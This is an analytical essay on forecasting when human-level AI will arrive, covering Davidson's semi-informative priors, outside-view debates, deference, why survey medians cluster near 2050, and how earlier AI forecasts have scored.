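Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to do without such judgments. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI became a field, and has since been told once a year how much research and computing power went into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet. By AGI he meant software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what probability this person should give to AGI being built by 2036.

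The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a classic rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. If it has failed to happen in $n$ tries and one knows nothing else, the chance on the next try is $1/(n+2)$. After 64 years of failure up to 2020, the chance of human-level AI is one in 66 for the next year and about 20% for the period to 2036. But the rule starts from a 50% chance in the very first year and implies a 91% chance within the first ten, and hardly any ambitious research succeeds that quickly. The result also depends on what counts as a try. Counting months instead of years raises the 91% to 99%.

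Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year, $f$. In the version he mostly uses, the chance next year after $n$ failures is

$$\frac{1}{n+1/f}$$

and the chance within the next $k$ years is

$$\frac{k}{n+1/f+k-1}$$

With $f$ at 1/300 and 70 years of failure, the chance for next year is 1/370, and the chance over the next decade is 10/379, or 2.6%. The table shows the chances for other starting points, counting from 2026.

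| Chance in the first year | Chance in the next ten years | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12.3% | 2097 |
| 1/50 | 7.8% | 2145 |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 2195 |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 2395 |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 3095 |

The median dates are silly as predictions. They show how little one can learn from a record of failure about when the failure will end.

Seventy years of failed attempts also matter less than people tend to assume, lowering the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370. So these failures alone can't justify giving AGI a negligible chance in the coming decade. Anyone who holds that view must have some reason to think AGI would have seemed many centuries away even before anyone tried to build it.

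### Where the starting chance comes from

Davidson chose $f$ by comparing AGI with four kinds of case. He thought the most relevant was ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. The 11 successes he listed took a median of 75 years. Because that list leaves out failures, he cautiously gave AGI a 25% chance within a century of the field's start, which makes $f$ about 1/300. A more optimistic reading, a 50% chance within 50 years, makes $f$ 1/50.

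The other comparisons mostly set limits on $f$. Technologies that transform work and society are rare, perhaps two in history, which suggests that $f$ should be below 1/130. Scientists are also trying to build several such technologies now, and a high $f$ for all of them would imply a revolution every few years. The best data are on famous mathematical conjectures, about one in 170 of which is resolved in a given year, but proving a conjecture isn't much like building AGI. Davidson called all four arguments fairly weak and settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess.

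Counting years treats 1975 the same as 2025, although AI research involved far more people and chips in 2025. He therefore also counted each 1% increase in the total research done so far as one attempt. The number of AI papers published each year had been growing by about 11% a year, while American research as a whole had grown by 4.3%, so AI gets more attempts per year than an ordinary field. This method raises the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%. Counting each 1% increase in the size of the largest training run raises it to 15%.

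In his final estimate, he initially gives the three ways of counting equal weight, allows a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and gives some weight to the idea that serious attempts only began around 2000. The resulting probability of AGI is 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18%, and 20% by 2100. He also calculated that if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2025, the probability for 2036 drops to 4.6%.

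That update leaves out how fast computing power has grown since. Under his central assumptions, the largest training run would grow about 20,000-fold between 2020 and 2036. By September 2025 it had grown about 1,700-fold, which is three quarters of the way, counting growth in successive 1% increases. Continuing his compute calculation from there, with $f$ still at 1/300, gives a probability of about 13% for the next ten years if training runs keep growing fivefold a year, and about half that if spending stops rising at the start of 2029.

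A commenter under *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the report, called the approach useless because nobody can identify a "first trial" of AGI or sensibly give it a probability. Davidson had anticipated part of this objection and also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After about 50 years, these agreed with his simpler model to within a factor of two. That agreement offers only limited reassurance, because neither kind of model uses any information about how many steps remain.

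In replies under *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, he admitted that knowing AGI hadn't arrived may have lowered the range he chose for $f$. If so, he counted the failure of AGI to arrive twice, in choosing $f$ and again in the formula, and the result is too low.

The report deliberately leaves out everything AI can do, so the person in isolation has never seen a language model. This omission is the main reason not to stop at these numbers. Even the report's most generous settings, with a high $f$, a start in 2000 and attempts counted in computing power, give only a 28% chance by 2036. Anyone whose median is earlier than 2036 has to get it from evidence about AI itself.

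### What people call the outside view

Davidson looked up comparable cases, which is what Kahneman and Lovallo meant by the outside view. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) complained that people now use the phrase for many other things. He listed eight things he had heard called the outside view, including extending a trend, averaging several methods by feel, trusting a crowd of experts, and doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. Cotra's brain-based model is on both this list and his list of things people call the inside view. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses of the phrase involve comparable cases.

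He objects that people trust the looser methods because of evidence that supports only the strict one. Good evidence shows that people plan better when they check how long similar projects took. That evidence doesn't justify adding ten years to a date because AI researchers seem excitable. But people using either method can say that "on the outside view" it will take longer, and a listener can't tell which of them has data. He wanted forecasters to drop both terms and name the method they used.

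Some readers defended the terms. One wrote that remembering to take the outside view had often improved their predictions, and that people misuse plenty of good words. Another still found it helpful to distinguish between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. Kokotajlo replied that a milder rule, that people should say which method they mean, was very sensible, but he stood by the stronger one. The milder rule seems to be enough, since most of the harm comes from not knowing which method a speaker used, and the speaker can fix that by adding a clause.

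A forecaster who uses base rates still has to choose which cases to compare AI with. *Inside/Outside View*, a guide to the terms, points out that this year's Christmas shopping is a lot like last year's, so last year's delays are a good guide. The internet is much less like agriculture. Someone who compares the internet with television instead gets a different forecast, and neither side can show that the other has chosen wrongly.

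The best argument for using comparable cases is that even poor ones rule some things out. Davidson thought values of $f$ from 1/3000 to 1/50 were defensible. These values imply a 0.3% to 7.8% chance of AGI in the next decade, which is a wide range in relative terms. But even the highest figure makes AGI by 2036 unlikely, and someone who forecasts it should be able to explain how AI differs from most ambitious research.

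### Mixing two models

Suppose a model built on AI trends gives AGI an 80% chance by 2035, and a base-rate model gives it 5%. Someone who puts 60% of their trust in the first and 40% in the second gets

$$0.6\times 0.80+0.4\times 0.05=0.50$$

so 2035 is their median date. Neither model has a median anywhere near it. If the trend model has the same chance of success in each remaining year, its own median is 2030. The base-rate model could be Davidson's formula with $f$ at 1/100, which has a median of 2195.

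| Weight on the trend model | Combined median |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2030 |
| 80% | 2031 |
| 60% | 2035 |
| 50% | 2040 |
| 40% | 2060 |
| 20% | 2127 |

Lowering the weight on the trend model from 80% to 60% moves the median date four years later, but lowering it from 50% to 40% moves it twenty years later. Once the trend model has less than half the weight, it can't bring the total probability to 50% even if it gives a probability of 100%. The rest has to come from the base rate, which rises by only half a percentage point a year. Two people who agree on both models but weight them slightly differently can therefore publish dates twenty years apart.

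The weights should also change as time passes. If 2035 passes without AGI, that counts against the trend model, which gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving by then, and in favor of the base-rate model. By Bayes' rule, the weight on the trend model drops from 60% to 24%, and the combined median jumps from 2035 to about 2127. The forecaster wouldn't have changed their mind about anything, even though the jump would look like a collapse of confidence. The original forecast already gave a 25% chance that AGI would take until 2127 or longer.

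Kokotajlo particularly disliked the habit of picking such weights by intuition, which he said forecasting tournaments don't support. An alternative is to treat the base rate as a starting point and ask how strongly the evidence about AI should move it:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{AGI by 2035})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{no AGI by 2035})}$$

A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. To move from there to 50%, a forecaster has to believe that AI in 2026 is 19 times as likely to look the way it does if AGI is less than a decade away than if it isn't. A forecaster who thinks it is only ten times as likely should say 34%. Nobody can measure this ratio either, but a forecaster can argue for it with particular evidence, such as the growth in the length of tasks that AI completes. It is hard to defend a weight of 60% this way.

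### Borrowed dates

Most people who mention a date for human-level AI took it from someone they trust instead of estimating it themselves. This is reasonable when that person has spent months on the question, but listeners make a mistake when they count every repetition of the date as new evidence. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that everything his community knew about timelines came from the same ten or so people.

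If $w_i$ is the share of a group that takes its date from source $i$, and the sources are independent and equally reliable, the group's average is worth about as much as

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

separate opinions. Take a hundred people of whom 50 repeat Greta's date, 30 repeat Hal's and 20 have each worked out their own. The formula gives 2.9. A poll of all hundred would look impressive and tell you about as much as asking three people who had never met.

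Deference can hide disagreement too. Suppose one colleague's own reasoning leads to 2030 and another's to 2050. If they respect each other and split the difference, both will say 2040. A third person who hears 2040 twice will think the matter is fairly settled, even though the only two people who studied it reached dates 20 years apart on their own.

Clarke proposed that people say whose view they are repeating, and that anyone who asks for a date also ask where it came from. In one of his sample answers, the speaker gives a median of 2030, says it came from spending half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's model, and admits not knowing whether the model's assumptions are right. This answer takes a few seconds longer than "2030" and is far more useful to the listener. The two colleagues could likewise each give two dates, one from before they talked and one from after.

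Clarke then surveyed 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people often discuss AI timelines, in October 2022 and asked them to name the three sources they deferred to most. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports that the most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as common as any other. Kokotajlo, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Holden Karnofsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano came next, well ahead of the rest. Giving more points to first choices than to third choices didn't change the ranking much.

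Even among these few names, Clarke grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their views rest on similar assumptions. Too many people may have answered "myself", since that sounds better than admitting they copied a date, and a commenter suggested that the survey really showed whom people "claim to defer to". Respondents volunteered and weren't asked how much weight they gave each name, so the survey can't show how many independent opinions the community had, but it does suggest that Clarke's guess of about ten was not far off.

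When so many people rely on one forecaster, her revisions and mistakes spread quickly. Cotra had moved her median from 2050 to 2040 two months before the survey. If half of a group repeats her date, that revision moves the group's average five years earlier, even though only she has reconsidered anything. Everyone who had adopted her date had also adopted her low estimate of how fast algorithms improve, probably without knowing it.

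Hardly deferring at all also has problems. A commenter under *Broad Timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years, and said that deferring to other experts didn't make their estimate much later. If the commenter gave a third of the weight to people who put the chance at 15%, the 50% would fall to 38%. So the commenter must either give such people very little weight or defer mainly to experts who already agree with them. Either could be right, but a reader would want to know which.

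## Why many medians fall near mid-century

Surveys, expert panels and Cotra's compute model have all given median dates near 2050 for something like human-level AI. If these methods were independent and based on good information, their agreement would be strong evidence for the date.

| Forecast | Year asked | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2011 | 2050 | 39 |
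| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 2040 | 27–28 |
| AI Impacts | 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| Cotra's model | 2020 | 2052 | 32 |
| AI Impacts | 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| AI Impacts | 2024 | 2042 | 18 |
| LEAP experts | 2026 | 2050 | 24 |

Some of the agreement comes from which dates people quote. The four AI Impacts rounds produced eight headline dates, and the four for full automation of labor (FAOL) lie between 2098 and 2164. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list the group updated until 2024, also includes two sources that few people cite, a 2005 poll of 26 technology specialists with a median of 2085 and a set of interviews from 2011 and 2012 with a median of 2035. The dates in the table still lie closer together than one would expect from such different sources, and there are several possible reasons.

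### Always the same distance away

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. They used 95 predictions collected by researchers at the Singularity Institute, the earliest from the 1950s. After reducing each prediction to a single date, they found that the dates most often fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They found no evidence for the rumour that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths.

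Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result, that experts' predictions look like everyone else's, was a mistake. Katja Grace explained in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* (2016) that their dataset had no column for expertise. The column they had used recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, so Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec counted as experts in some rows and non-experts in others. Both agreed with her. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them, and much of the clustering remained. Of the predictions by people working on AGI, 54% fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. He warned that the data were very sparse.

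In the AI Impacts surveys, the forecast wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024, so the distance was not constant. A constant 45-year wait would have put the 2024 forecast at 2069 instead of 2042. The waits in the last two rounds do fall within 15 to 25 years, but the wait was shrinking quickly as it passed through that range. A straight line through all nine dates in the table rises by only about two weeks a year, whereas a constant distance would make it rise by a full year every year.

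In the 2010s, median forecasts stayed about forty years away, rather than the twenty in the joke. Zhang and colleagues noted in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) that most surveys before 2016 had given dates between 2035 and 2050, while most since then had given dates between 2040 and 2070. The median was 39 years away in the 2011 survey and 41 in the 2019 one. The wait began to shrink quickly only after 2022.

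Some individual forecasters haven't kept human-level AI a fixed number of years away either. Since 1999, Kurzweil has predicted it by 2029, according to a 2024 review of timelines by the research group Convergence Analysis. The time left until his date has therefore fallen from thirty years to three. Cotra's forecast went from 32 years away in 2020 to 18 in 2022.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls the tendency "moving horizon" bias and notes that little data supports it. The bias may mostly affect people who volunteer a prediction, since someone who expects AI in 2150 has little reason to announce it, and someone who expects it next year risks being proved wrong soon. Surveys may be less affected because they also include people who would never have published a date.

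### Two camps and one average

A pooled date can fall at mid-century because some people expect human-level AI soon and others expect it much later. Suppose 40% of a group has a median of 2032, the other 60% has a median of 2100, and each person assumes a constant yearly chance of arrival. The average of their probability curves reaches 50% around 2050, 18 years from the nearest individual median. If the share with the earlier median rose to 60%, the pooled date would move to 2038, even without any new information about AI.

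In 2016, survey respondents who had studied in Asia gave 2046 as the date for human-level AI, those who had studied in North America gave 2090, and the pooled date was 2061. Walsh's survey of AI researchers a few months later also gave 2061. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* points out that the differences between the two surveys are tiny compared with the gap between regions.

Domain experts and superforecasters don't necessarily come to agree after discussing their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked participants how likely it was that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would believe by 2050 that AGI exists. Convergence Analysis reports that after months of discussion, the median forecast was 46% among domain experts and 21% among superforecasters.

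The answers in Müller and Bostrom also varied widely. Among the most-cited researchers, the median was 2050, the mean was 2072, and the standard deviation was 110 years. This spread is weaker evidence for two camps, because respondents could pick any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers can produce a standard deviation that large.

Pooling explains why few people may hold the published date, but not why that date is so often near 2050, since different camps would give a different average. It also doesn't explain Cotra's 2052 very well. Her model combines early and late scenarios, but its result doesn't depend much on combining them. Scott Alexander found that even with slower growth in spending and algorithms, four of her six anchors give medians between 2030 and 2070 when each is given all the weight.

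### Round numbers and fixed prompts

People asked to name a calendar year tend to pick one that ends in zero. Three of the four groups in Müller and Bostrom's survey had medians of exactly 2040 or 2050. Sandberg and Bostrom's respondents gave 2050 for a 50% chance and 2150 for a 90% chance, and LEAP's experts gave 2050. The AI Impacts surveys ask for a number of years instead, and people tend to give round numbers there too. Among those who gave a number of years in 2023, the median individual answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years.

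Rounding to the nearest decade moves an answer by at most five years, for example from 2046 to 2050. It can't explain why medians stayed near mid-century for fifteen years while expectations about AI changed.

The choice of prompts can affect medians more. Michie's 1972 respondents had to choose from a short list of time spans, so their median of 50 years was bound to be one of the options. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, half the respondents estimated the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, and their median answer for 40 years was 50%.

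Some respondents may treat the last prompt, 40 years, as "the distant future" and give it an even chance. If everyone did so, the median would always be 40 years away, whatever people believed about AI. Surveys between 2016 and 2022 found medians close to that, at 38 to 45 years. This effect can't fully explain the results, because the fixed prompts gave a pooled wait of 34 years in 2023. A surveyor could measure the effect by asking some respondents about 10, 20 and 40 years and others about 10, 30 and 100.

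### Likely this century, at an unknown time

The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median of 2050 for LEAP's experts, but this figure leaves out arrivals after 2100. Including them would move the median to about 2057. No other forecast in the table has this cut-off, so it can't explain why the other medians fall near mid-century.

However, the experts' 80% chance of arrival before 2100 points to an explanation that may apply more widely. Imagine a forecaster who accepts the 80% but has no idea about timing, and so gives each year the same chance $q$ until AGI arrives. Counting 74 years from 2026,

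$$1-(1-q)^{74}=0.8$$

which makes $q$ about 2.2%. The table compares this forecaster's dates with the experts', in both cases supposing that AGI arrives before 2100.

| | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP's median expert | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 |
| Same chance every year | 2036 | 2050 | 2068 |

Someone who thinks AGI is likely this century, but knows nothing else about when it will arrive, would give dates much like the experts', only slightly more spread out. Individual panelists may know a great deal more, but the published numbers don't reflect it, and their knowledge may cancel out when the Institute takes medians.

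Cotra's model gives a similar result. It puts the chance at 78% by 2100, and a constant yearly chance that reaches the same total would put the median at about 2057, five years after hers. Her model adds something in the near term, where it reaches 10% in 2031, while the constant yearly chance gets there by 2026.

The best general explanation for the cluster seems to be that people tend to arrive at a median near 2050 when they are fairly confident that AI will reach human level this century but unsure of the decade. This would also explain why forecasters with a definite view about timing mostly give other dates.

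### How far apart forecasters are now

Metaculus users had a median of 2041 for AGI in February 2023 and 2031 a year later, according to Convergence Analysis. In late July 2026, Metaculus listed October 2032, from about 1,900 forecasters. On its easier question about "weakly general AI", which doesn't require a robot, the date was August 2028. LEAP's experts gave 2050 in spring 2026 for an AGI that needs no physical skills. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and people who expect AGI soon are probably more interested in these questions.

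FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks 15 forecasters, nearly all named individuals, who have published at least two dated forecasts with ranges. The milestone is roughly that AI could do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, though FutureSearch admits that this stretches what some of the forecasters meant. The chart runs from 2026 to 2046, ending about where the survey medians begin. Its early range is partly due to selection, since people who expect AGI in 2090 have little reason to publish an update every year.

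These forecasters tend to revise their dates in the same direction at the same time. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025, only Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours moved his earlier, while Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus crowd all moved theirs later. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier again. The post's author finds this pattern troubling, because a good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next revision. Someone who says 2034 now but expects to say 2030 next year should already be saying something closer to 2030.

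The gap between AI company staff and everyone else is wider still. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares August 2026 surveys of 1,334 Anthropic employees and 10,980 American adults. The staff poll is closer to a survey of insiders than Palisade's interviews, but it covers one company, and its questions were about what AI will be able to do by a given year, not when human-level AI will arrive. By 2030, 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their own work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* adds that the median employee expected AI to be able to do 95% of the work of developing a new AI model by the end of 2030.

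Anthropic's employees and the public disagree much less about what AI can do now than about its future. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group thought existing AI could design, run and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. Nine in ten employees expected this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Depending on the task, 19% to 40% of the public thought AI would never be able to do it, compared with at most 2% of employees.

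Anthropic employees who have watched successive models arrive have seen how fast they improve, as well as how good the latest one is. Access to unreleased models could therefore help explain the gap, though TecnoAndroid argues that it can't, since it would also affect what people think AI can do today. Employees also chose to work at Anthropic, and its business depends on people expecting a lot from AI. The poll can't separate what employees have learned from what they already believed or have reason to hope.

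On average, American workers estimated that AI could do 28% of their own work by 2030, while Anthropic's staff estimated 75%. Part of the difference arises because the two groups do different work, as an electrician's job is different from a programmer's. But among Americans in computing, engineering and science who regularly use AI at work, the average was 40%, which closes only about a quarter of the gap.

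The method also makes the public look a little more confident than it is. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, 12% to 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the analysis left them out. Counting them would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

The public sometimes expects human-level AI sooner than specialists do. In a 2023 Sentience Institute survey of 1,099 Americans, cited by Convergence Analysis, the median answers were 2025 for AGI and 2028 for human-level AI.

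### One definition, three dates

Different definitions account for some of this spread, but three forecasters who agreed on a definition still gave very different dates. In November 2023 Oliver Habryka, who runs the website LessWrong, hosted a written discussion between Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil called *AI Timelines*. Each forecast when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people were then doing entirely remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away (2027), Cotra's 13 (2036) and Erdil's 40 (2063). That 36-year range is much wider than the four-year gap between Metaculus's forecasts for its two definitions of AGI, which come from much the same crowd.

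Kokotajlo and Cotra both reasoned from computing power. They agreed that companies could scale up quickly for a few years by buying chips that were already available, but that growth would then slow because it would depend on building more chip factories. Kokotajlo thought AI would probably reach human level before this slowdown. Cotra thought it would more likely happen afterwards, and slower growth spreads the remaining probability over many more years.

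Cotra and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how soon AI would speed up AI research. Cotra had seen companies take longer than she expected to turn language models into products, and she expected similar trouble in making them useful for research. Kokotajlo replied that a company can use a rough tool internally long before it is fit to sell.

Erdil thought models based on computing power deserved weight but left too much out. He expected obstacles that nobody had listed, and he doubted that AI would soon become much better at applying what it learned on one task to another. He thought that without that improvement, AI would keep some weaknesses that stopped it from fully automating research, so progress wouldn't speed up much. Kokotajlo objected to adding a general allowance for delay to a measured trend. He argued that projects run late because people plan them badly, but a graph of past growth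 already includes the delays.

The objection is sound for the trend itself, but it doesn't support the claim that reaching a certain point on the trend would be enough to automate remote work. An unlisted obstacle would undermine that claim.

Erdil's forecast has moved the most since the discussion. By April 2025 his median for remote work was about 2045, 18 years earlier than before. Kokotajlo's has moved slightly later. He once expected AI to be able to do nearly all remote jobs in November 2027. By August 2026, that month was his median for the automated coder, which he expects to arrive before AI that can do those jobs.

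Cotra, who later joined METR, found in early 2026 that her month-old forecasts for AI's software skills were already much too conservative. FutureSearch lists 15 forecasters, apparently from earliest predicted date to latest, with Kokotajlo first, Cotra eleventh and Erdil last. The three are in the same order as in 2023, but the gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil has shrunk from 36 years to about 17 at most.

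## How accurate the forecasts have been so far

Human-level AI hasn't arrived, so nobody can yet say whether Kokotajlo or Erdil is closer to the truth about when it will. But forecasters have also made shorter-term predictions, about things such as test scores, games and company revenue, and many of those can now be checked. They give some idea of how well people have judged the speed of AI progress.

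The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the probability a forecaster gave to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Giving 70% to something that then happens scores 0.09, and giving 70% to something that doesn't scores 0.49, so lower is better.

Michie's respondents in 1972 gave a median date of 2022 for human-level AI, and the year passed without it. That tells us very little about their accuracy, because a median is a 50% forecast, and half of all well-judged medians should pass before the event happens. A single median date also gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens by then. Judging accuracy requires many forecasts, or forecasts with probabilities far from 50%.

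### The 2016 survey, scored in 2023

In 2016, AI Impacts also asked researchers about 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. The researchers estimated how many years it would be until each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Levermore (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, checked the median answers six and a half years later. Because laboratories rarely announce what they could do but haven't done, he counted a task as feasible only if someone had publicly done it. He allowed a year for the work, so he tested the forecasts for the first five and a half years.

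By his count AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, and the forecasts implied about 9.

| Chance the median researcher gave | Tasks | Done |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| Over 90% | 1 | 1 |

The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. When Levermore recalculated it as if the researchers had expected every wait to be 1.5 times longer, the score worsened to about 0.27. With waits 1.5 times shorter, it worsened to 0.29. So the researchers seem to have judged the overall speed of progress about right.

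The researchers were much less good at predicting which tasks AI would achieve sooner. Giving every task the same 28% chance (9 out of 32) would have produced a Brier score of 0.216, almost exactly the researchers' score. Part of the reason is that Levermore rounded down, so a task that had passed its 10% date but not its 50% date counted as a 10% forecast. He says this is unfair to the researchers. He also found that randomly shuffling the forecasts among the tasks worsened the score to 0.31, and took this as slight evidence that researchers knew which areas would progress fastest. But shuffled forecasts are easy to beat, because shuffling assigns confident forecasts to the wrong tasks, which raises the Brier score sharply.

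The result also depends on a few verdicts. Levermore decided that AI could not yet write a high-school history essay that would get high marks. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, counted the task as done in 2023, exactly the median date, and used it as his best example of the researchers' foresight. But accepting his verdict would worsen Levermore's score from 0.21 to 0.24, because the essay counted as a 10% forecast. Levermore had already changed his mind about two other tasks within days of publishing, which moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21. Answering 50% to everything would score 0.25, so changing a couple of debatable verdicts could make a fairly good record look useless.

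Alexander scored the survey more simply, by comparing each median date with the year AI did the task. Six tasks came earlier than the median date, and six came later or were overdue. The only result outside the researchers' 90% range was for the video game Angry Birds. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players by then, and it hadn't.

### The same questions in 2022

AI Impacts repeated the questions with the same wording in the summer of 2022, and the answers were far less accurate. According to Alexander, AI managed nine tasks earlier than the new median dates and none later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening that early.

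| Task | 2016 median | 2022 median | First done, as judged in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players of Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not yet |
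| Prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | Not yet |

AI had already won at poker three years before the survey in which researchers predicted it would take until 2027. Some of them may have assumed that no task on the list had been done already. That wouldn't explain why the median forecasts ranged from four to ten years for five tasks that ChatGPT did about three months after the survey closed.

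Only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had also answered in 2016, but the two groups were the same kind of people, and it would be strange if the field had become bad at forecasting in six years. Alexander suspects that it was never very good. In both surveys, researchers put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, medium-sounding ones five to ten years away and the hardest ones about fifty. In 2016 they were right about the medium-sounding tasks. By 2022 those tasks were months away or already done, so the same habit led to bad forecasts. Between the two surveys, the typical task's predicted date moved three years later, half the six years it would have moved if researchers had kept every task the same distance away.

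The outcome in the last row of the table has changed since Alexander wrote. After the mathematical results of autumn 2026, it is hard to deny that AI can prove theorems worthy of a top journal, four decades before the median date forecast in 2016. But the same researchers had also given a 10% chance of this happening by 2026, so the result was surprising but didn't prove their forecast as a whole wrong. The median date in the 2022 survey was 29 years earlier than in the 2016 one, so the forecasts for this task, at least, had improved.

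### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament can be used to compare experts with superforecasters. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known, including four about AI. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
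|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters did worse than the experts on every question. All four outcomes depend on how quickly language models improve, so they are closer to one test of the forecasts than to four. If they were independent, the experts' forecasts would have made the whole set about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' did.

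The tournament's climate questions help show how much credit the AI experts deserve. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million, and the climate experts' was 0.60 million. In both fields the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about carbon capture. Across all the questions, the two groups were nearly equally accurate. The AI experts may have understood something that the superforecasters didn't, or they may have been as optimistic as specialists usually are, in a field where progress happened to be fast.

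Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much better than a typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat the rule either. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which favours the rule.

AI also seems harder to forecast than other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis in which Metaculus forecasts beat Laplace's rule of succession by a score of 1.25 over 1,373 questions on all subjects, but by only 0.88 over the 56 about AI. The AI questions may just have been more difficult.

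### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasters did better in a survey run by the website AI Digest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people who predicted, around the start of 2025, what AI would be able to do by the end of that year. Most were early in their careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right on FrontierMath and on a test of open-ended machine-learning problems. They were 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test and about seven too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports a much worse record for other forecasters over the previous 18 months. It includes LEAP's questions, which Todd had answered himself as a panelist.

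| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% (AI Digest median) | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | About 3 hours (most of LEAP), 6 hours (Todd) | Past 3 hours by May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
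| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (AI Digest median) | $30.4 billion |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

(The revenue figures are annualised, meaning a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve.)

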